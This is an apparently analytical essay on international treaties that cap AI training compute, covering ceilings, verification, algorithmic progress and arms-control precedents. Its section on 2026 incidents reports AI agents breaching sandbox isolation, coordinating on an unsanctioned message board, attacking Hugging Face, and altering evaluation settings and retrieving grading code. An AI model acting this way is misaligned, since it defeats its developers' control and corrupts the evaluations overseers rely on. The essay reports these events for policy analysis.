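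A half-finished training run is a harder case. A company might plan to use 10²⁷ FLOP and have completed 6 × 10²⁶ when its government agrees to a ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶. The company would have to abandon computation worth about $600 million at MIRI's estimated price per operation. Raising the common ceiling to 10²⁷ would let the company finish the model, but it would also let every other developer train one as large.

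The negotiators could instead make an exception for that single run, as the negotiators of 1922 did for Britain's oversized *Hood*. The ceiling would stay the same for everyone else, but B would object to A having a model that nobody else could match. Alternatively, A's government could compensate the company. A few hundred million dollars is a small sum for a state, and the money would not have to leave the country. Compensating the company for the profits it had hoped to make would be far more expensive, and nobody could calculate those profits reliably.

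Hopes for the next models are probably a stronger obstacle to a ceiling at today's frontier than the money already spent. Governments and companies may expect these models to produce new medicines, faster economic growth or a military advantage, and such a ceiling seems to take all of this away. Because nobody has trained the models yet, people can easily exaggerate what they would do, and it is hard to prove that a claim is exaggerated.

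However, models would keep improving under a fixed ceiling as long as developers kept finding better algorithms. Training compute adjusted for such improvements is called effective compute. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year. If a treaty stopped the growth in training compute, effective compute would still grow threefold a year, which is about two-fifths of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale.

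Governments that wanted the benefits of AI would therefore still get many of them, but later. The real pace could be slower than this, because developers may need ever larger experiments to find better algorithms. It would also be slower if the treaty restricted research on algorithms, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does.

### A limit that nobody has reached

Negotiators can avoid many of these disputes by setting the ceiling above every existing training run. No company then has to stop a run when the agreement is signed, and no minister has to explain why a data centre is idle. The losses come later because the ceiling restricts only models that do not exist yet. Governments would also have time to register chips and train inspectors before anyone reached the limit.

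Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP had this advantage in March 2025, when it was at least twice the size of any known run. *A Narrow Path* proposes the same ceiling, and its design suggests another reason for the number. Regulators could already refuse to license a dangerous model from 10²⁵ FLOP upwards, so the ceiling serves only as an outer limit that no licence could override. Both proposals also limit the speed of computation. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison gives strict limits of 10¹⁹ operations a second for *A Narrow Path* and 10²⁰ for Aguirre's proposal. A single training cluster held to these limits would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP under *A Narrow Path* and almost four months under Aguirre's proposal. A company would probably choose a smaller run over a three-year wait, so the ceiling in *A Narrow Path* is less permissive than it looks.

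By December 2026, a ceiling of 10²⁷ left little room above the largest runs and was close to a freeze at the existing level, rounded up. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra was already about 90% of the ceiling, and one outside guess put Anthropic's postponed run at 1.5 times the ceiling. To leave the leader as much room as Aguirre's figure did in 2025, negotiators would now need a ceiling of about 2 × 10²⁷, or 10²⁸ if they insisted on a power of ten. Negotiators who want a limit that binds nobody therefore have to choose a higher number each year.

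A gap between the frontier and the ceiling also closes quickly. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the leading country would reach a ceiling set at twice today's frontier in five months, and one set at ten times the frontier in 17 months. Its companies would then face the losses that negotiators had avoided when they signed, and would press their government to ask for a higher ceiling. If each government had a veto over changes, a rival content with the existing ceiling could block the increase.

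Governments that only needed time to prepare inspections could set the ceiling at the frontier and give it a later starting date. Developers might hurry to complete larger runs before that date. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1972 and agreed to observe their limits from the day of signature. A similar provisional promise about AI would be harder to check because the inspectors would not yet be in place.

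### What inspectors can find

A government is unlikely to accept any ceiling if it thinks its rival will cheat. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, likewise holds that a deal requires mutual self-interest rather than trust. Both arguments depend on verification. According to Hsiao (2026) in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, Amodei has conceded that a verifiable limit between the U.S. and China may be out of reach.

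The evidence on detection favours high ceilings. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find a site with 10,000 H100s, because its 10 megawatts of power require cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

Electricity records are less helpful, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chip factories also draw large, steady loads. There are also far more small sites to check. By one estimate, there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

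The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach various ceilings if its chips ran at full speed.

| Ceiling | 10,000 H100s (about 10 megawatts) | 100,000 H100s (about 100 megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 months | 12 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 19 months | 2 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 38 months | 4 months |

A site that satellites could easily miss would exceed a ceiling of 10²⁴ in little more than a day. It would need over a year and a half to exceed a ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶, which gives intelligence agencies and whistleblowers time to notice it. This is a strong argument against the lowest ceilings in the literature, but a much weaker one for going above the frontier, because moving from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ only doubles a period that is already long.

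These times also assume that nobody deliberately hides a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult. A government that managed to hide 100,000 chips could exceed either ceiling within four months. Newer chips make the problem worse because a 10-megawatt site can perform more operations with them.

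The 10-megawatt figure rests on limited evidence. It comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who used software to look for data centres in satellite images. The software detected every site above 10 megawatts and missed every site below, but the sample included only four of the smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better than researchers with public data.

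Governments could also rely less on detection by tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. They would then need to search only for chips sold before the treaty, and the hidden ones would become less useful as they aged. But by Koopmanschap and Barten's rough estimate, perhaps a million existing chips would remain unaccounted for, which is far more than a forbidden training run would need. Better verification methods could widen the range of ceilings that both governments consider safe to sign. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, similarly expect verification to expand the scope for cooperation between the two countries.

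At sites that inspectors already know about, a complete halt to training may be easier to verify than any ceiling. To verify a halt, inspectors must confirm that the monitored chips run only approved models. Verifying a ceiling is arguably more demanding, because inspectors must allow some training and confirm that it stays below a certain number of FLOP (Lui, 2026, *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*). A high ceiling makes hidden sites less worrying, but inspectors would still have to measure the permitted runs, whether the limit was 5 × 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

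## What pushes negotiators below today's frontier?

A government that fears losing control of AI may think the largest models are already too big. Even a government content with today's frontier has reason to ask for a lower ceiling, because a fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models every year as developers learn to get more from each operation. The incidents of 2026 also weakened the claim that the present level has proved safe.

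### What a fixed ceiling allows later

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so each year developers need only a sixth as many operations to reach a given capability. That is twice the rate that Scher and colleagues cite. If governments fixed a ceiling at 10²⁶ FLOP, then after two years at the faster rate, a run at the ceiling could produce a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP when they signed. To hold effective compute steady, governments would have to lower the ceiling to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

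| Years after signing | Worth of a 10²⁶ run at sixfold a year | Ceiling that would cancel this | Worth of a 10²⁶ run at threefold a year | Ceiling that would cancel this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

A ceiling of 10²⁶ would be one-ninth of the estimated 9 × 10²⁶ for GPT-6 Astra, but developers would make up the difference in about 15 months if training efficiency improved sixfold a year, or in two years if it improved threefold.

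These figures assume that efficiency keeps rising at the same rate under a ceiling, but the ceiling might slow it. Some improvements help little in small runs and a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a design called mixture of experts might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Developers who could not train larger models would never discover the methods that work only at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that algorithmic progress might then be much slower, but counts the fact that METR foresaw no bottleneck as evidence against this.

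A ceiling could also speed up research, because it limits the size of a single run but leaves a company free to use its other chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. If a company doubled its research compute with chips it could no longer use for a giant run, the model implies about 37 per cent faster progress. Tadepalli therefore favours rules that restrict research compute. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, and the answer probably depends on how far below the frontier the ceiling is.

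### How fast are algorithms improving now?

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. As 机器之心 reports, he thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier of capability without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run, even with no limit on the speed of its internal research. If he is right, a ceiling at a ninth of the largest estimated run might hardly restrain the leading company. Anthropic has a policy interest in making this point, because it has argued since June 2026 that the threshold for large developers' legal duties should be lowered to 10²⁵ FLOP. But most of its models that year did need less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

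Better algorithms also make small clusters of chips more dangerous. backslashN notes that *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, treats publishing new algorithms as safe because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, some unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, or may be already.

METR's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss is a second, less direct sign of faster progress. Cotra and colleagues fitted two lines to the losses, with a break in February 2026. The second line falls 7.1 times as steeply as the first, with a range of roughly four to ten times. Extra compute also lowers loss, and OpenAI does not publish the compute behind each model, so the steeper line does not isolate algorithmic progress. Epoch's capability index did not speed up as much.

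A less dramatic explanation for the break, which gw (2026) argues for in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. If this explanation is right, the slow line understates the underlying rate of improvement and the fast line overstates it. OpenAI's loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year over the four years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is between the two rates.

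Anthropic's figures give gw some support. The loss of its released models fell by about 0.018 a year between March 2023 and February 2025, on the company's own scale, and by about 0.022 a year between April and November 2026. Including the unreleased November model raises the recent rate to about 0.043. Anthropic's recent rate of progress was therefore about 1.2 to 2.4 times the earlier one, far less than sevenfold. Negotiators could reasonably use sixfold a year as a working estimate of efficiency gains, but they would be unwise to write it into a treaty as a constant.

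### Warheads and cruisers

Arms negotiators met this problem with the 1972 agreement, which froze missile launchers but did not limit warheads. By 1979 the United States had 550 land-based missiles with three warheads each and 496 submarine missiles with about ten each. Those 1,046 missiles carried roughly 6,600 warheads, more than six times as many as they would have carried with one each, and the country had not added a launcher. The increase took about nine years from the first deployment of multiple-warhead missiles in 1970. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, AI developers achieve a similar gain from the same amount of compute in a little over a year.

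The United States was glad to leave multiple warheads out of the freeze because it was ahead in the technology. The Soviet Union then put multiple warheads on its own missiles, some of which were much larger, and by the late 1970s many Americans feared that the Soviet missiles could destroy theirs in the silos. A country that leads in algorithms may likewise prefer a treaty that leaves them out and regret it a few years later.

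After 1922, naval competition moved to cruisers. The Washington treaty limited battleships by number and tonnage, but navies could build any number of smaller warships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to eight inches. Admirals soon treated those maximums as the standard design. By 1930 the British Empire had completed or begun 15 cruisers with eight-inch guns and Japan 12, while Britain had built only two new battleships and Japan none. The London Naval Treaty of that year then limited the British Empire to 15 of these cruisers and Japan to 12, the numbers they had already reached. The United States, which had fewer, could build up to 18.

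The powers took eight years to close the gap, and the new limits accepted the ships it had allowed. A second agreement on AI might similarly have to accept whatever developers had learned under the first. Algorithms would also be harder to limit than cruisers, because inspectors can count ships in a harbour, while a better training method may be a few pages of code.

A ceiling that covered only pretraining would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, as Kaplan warned. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) relays Anthropic's warning that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A limit on total training compute would cover reinforcement learning, but it would not stop laboratories from looking for better methods.

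### MIRI's case for 10²⁴ FLOP

MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is the lowest of the four strict limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, and about a nine-hundredth of the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous, and they do not claim that models just above the ceiling are. They say that setting the ceiling too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. A ceiling that is too low deprives people of useful models for some years, but one that is too high may let someone build a superintelligence that no later agreement could undo.

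This reasoning depends on how a government weighs the two errors. Suppose it thinks human extinction would be ten thousand times worse than losing the benefits of larger models. It should accept the lower ceiling if that reduces the chance of extinction by more than one in ten thousand. A government that thinks the danger is remote, or expects larger models to save many lives, could follow the same reasoning and choose a higher ceiling, and knowing more about algorithms would not settle their disagreement.

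MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also lists algorithmic progress between drafting an agreement and putting it into force among the reasons for a conservative ceiling. In late 2025, the ceiling left a safety margin, at a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 and a fifth of that used for gpt-oss-120B. With algorithmic efficiency growing sixfold a year, that margin had disappeared by the end of 2026, when a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling would have been worth about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier. MIRI's argument would now support a lower ceiling.

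A round-number threshold can evidently persist after the reasons for it have changed, even among people who want strict limits. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) recommended a moratorium above 10²⁴ FLOP, with an international body to update the threshold as techniques improved. MIRI chose the same figure two years later, although by Ho and colleagues' estimate the same number of operations would by then have been 36 times as effective.

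One of two further rules supporting the ceiling limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Without it, developers could take a very large model from before the agreement and keep improving it with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did between GPT-4o and o3.

The other is a ban on research into better training algorithms and into methods that would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues expect a halt could last for decades. If research were unrestricted and training efficiency rose sixfold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match GPT-6 Astra's effective compute in less than four years. At threefold a year, it would take about six. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Intelligence agencies could interview them and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors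 could check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

### What a low ceiling would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. They add that verification might leak sensitive information and that the agreement would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course creates more.

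Some people who share MIRI's fear of losing control still oppose such a deep cut. They argue that safety researchers learn most from capable models and could use them as assistants, so a ban on training and research would delay the safety work that might one day justify lifting it. They also doubt that governments would keep to an agreement for decades. MIRI replies that the problem may be very hard and that a long halt gives people time to be careful. Much of this dispute is about whether developers can control models stronger than today's but not yet superintelligent.

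Kaplan has published early evidence that smaller models are not necessarily better behaved. Anthropic put four models through the same later stages of training and scored their misaligned behaviour in automated audits, where lower is better. According to 机器之心, the scores fell as the underlying models got larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to notice that it was being tested. If the pattern is real, a low ceiling that led companies to train small models with very intensive reinforcement learning could make those models less trustworthy, though they would still be less capable of doing harm.

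A ceiling of 10²⁴ would also be hard for governments to accept and for inspectors to police. Existing models would stay in use, so the public would keep the products it already had. But companies could not replace those models and, under the limit on further training, could do little to repair them. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to begin at 10²⁴, and they include a plan for reaching the full agreement in stages from present conditions.

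### Has experience shown the present level to be safe?

The absence of a catastrophe so far is some evidence that the present level is safe, but the record is too short to prove much. By December 2026, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, had been public for 17 months and GPT-6 Astra for about three. If models at a given scale carry a constant monthly risk of catastrophe, 17 months without one would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a risk above 16 per cent a month. Three months would rule out only a risk above 63 per cent. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is near that high, but their reasons come from what they know about the models, and the clean record adds very little.

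Existing AI systems have also caused security incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in what OpenAI called a "warning shot". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the company's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) notes that this happened during evaluations called ExploitGym.

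Nobody died, and the agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. But they worked together against their developer's restrictions, and a freeze at the present level would keep models of that kind in use and let every other country train its own. After July, one can fairly say that existing models have not caused a catastrophe, but it is much harder to say that their developers reliably control them.

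The incidents are not a clear reason for a lower ceiling, though. A limit on the size of each model would not have stopped OpenAI from running 1,200 agents at once. Better isolation and monitoring would have addressed the failure more directly, and companies can improve both at any level of training compute.

### How an incident could change the obvious number

A worse incident might make an earlier level stand out more than the present one. Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP caused a disaster, and the largest model before it had used 9 × 10²⁶. Politicians would probably ask to return to the level before the disaster, much as NATO wanted to return to the time before the SS-20. Developers would have recently stayed within that level, and everyone would understand the reason for choosing it. Even officials who had never heard of FLOP could describe the limit as the size of the last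 safe model.

This would happen only if people blamed the disaster on the model's size. They might instead blame a careless company, a criminal who misused the model or a fault in its reinforcement learning, and ask for stricter supervision with no change in the ceiling. The July incidents had roughly that effect. Within weeks, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter did not name an earlier level to return to. In September, Amodei also called for a slower advance.

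The country whose company had caused the disaster would lose the most from a return to an earlier level, since its rivals might have nothing above that level to give up. It could argue that the fault was particular to one model, and its rivals could answer that any model of that size might fail in the same way. Neither side would know, but the disaster would make the rivals' argument more persuasive.

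Negotiators could include a clause that automatically lowers the ceiling after a serious incident. They would have to define "serious" first, because minor incidents are common. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a count of 370 AI incidents in 2025, of which 211 involved malicious actors. Finke considers the reverse clause, under which governments could relax the limits after a period without incidents, and warns that someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage one. A country that was behind could likewise stage an incident to lower the leader's ceiling.

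### Starting at the present level and moving down

Governments could also start the ceiling at the present level and agree on a way to change it later. No developer would have to scale back when the agreement is signed, and governments could still adjust the ceiling as algorithms improve. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a good precedent. It required industrial countries first to freeze their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals at 1986 levels, then to cut it by 20 per cent from 1993 and by half from 1998. The parties later tightened this to an almost complete ban.

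A treaty on compute could include a schedule of the same kind. The ceiling would have to halve about every four and a half months to cancel a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, or about every seven and a half months to cancel a threefold gain. Halving it every six months would be a natural compromise and easy to remember. Starting from 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that schedule would reach MIRI's 10²⁴ in about five years. The two proposals would then differ mainly in how quickly developers had to reduce their training compute.

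The schedule would keep only part of the present level's advantage. The starting point would still stand out, but the parties would have to bargain over how fast the ceiling should fall, and no rate stands out as the present level does. Companies would also know in advance that within months they could no longer train a model as large as one they already had. Officials might accept this more readily than an immediate cut, since people tend to mind distant losses less. They might also sign expecting to change the schedule before it began to hurt. As the ceiling fell, inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller hidden sites.

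A second approach is to let a technical body adjust the compute ceiling. Governments could agree that nobody may train a model more capable than the best one on a set date, and each year the body could work out how many operations that allowed. This would suit Troitskiy's view that principles come before numbers. The present level would remain the basis of the agreement, and no one would have to predict how fast algorithms would improve. But the body would need to know how efficient the best methods were, and companies would have a strong reason to hide their improvements if disclosing them lowered the ceiling.

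Lifland and colleagues suggest a related arrangement for American companies. Regulators would require them to use at least, say, 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety work that they publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. Regulators would adjust these shares as they measured the models' capabilities. This would limit research compute, which a ceiling on single training runs does not restrict. But governments would have to inspect the companies' operations much more closely than a simple ceiling requires, and rivals may find that difficult to accept from each other.

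With either a schedule or a technical body, much depends on what happens when the parties disagree. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the existing ceiling stays in place if the United States or China vetoes a lasting change. A fixed ceiling permits more capable models each year, so that rule favours whichever government wants stronger models. If the ceiling instead fell automatically unless both agreed to stop it, the veto would favour the more cautious government. Negotiators who had quickly agreed to start at the present level might therefore spend months arguing over this clause. The Montreal Protocol avoids a single-country veto by letting a two-thirds majority tighten the controls for everyone, but neither superpower is likely to accept that for AI.

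Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as an outsider catching up. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months.

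Of these designs, a limited term best preserves the advantage of the present level. The parties can adopt the existing number without agreeing on a rate of reduction or creating a powerful technical body, and each knows that it is not accepting the other's position permanently. SALT I's short term made its unequal totals easier to accept in the same way. But a limited term doesn't account for algorithmic progress. If the ceiling stayed fixed for five years, sixfold annual gains would multiply the effective compute it allowed almost eight-thousandfold, and threefold gains about 240-fold. Finke's conditions concern when to raise the limit, but under either estimate algorithmic progress would have loosened it enormously before the parties agreed on any conditions.

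The end of the term is also a risk. Finke points out that companies that expected the agreement to lapse could use the final years to prepare for rapid growth, and that opponents of renewal could organise around the end date. A shorter term would limit the loosening but bring that date closer. With a one-year term, governments could start again each year from the latest evidence, but they would be negotiating almost continuously.
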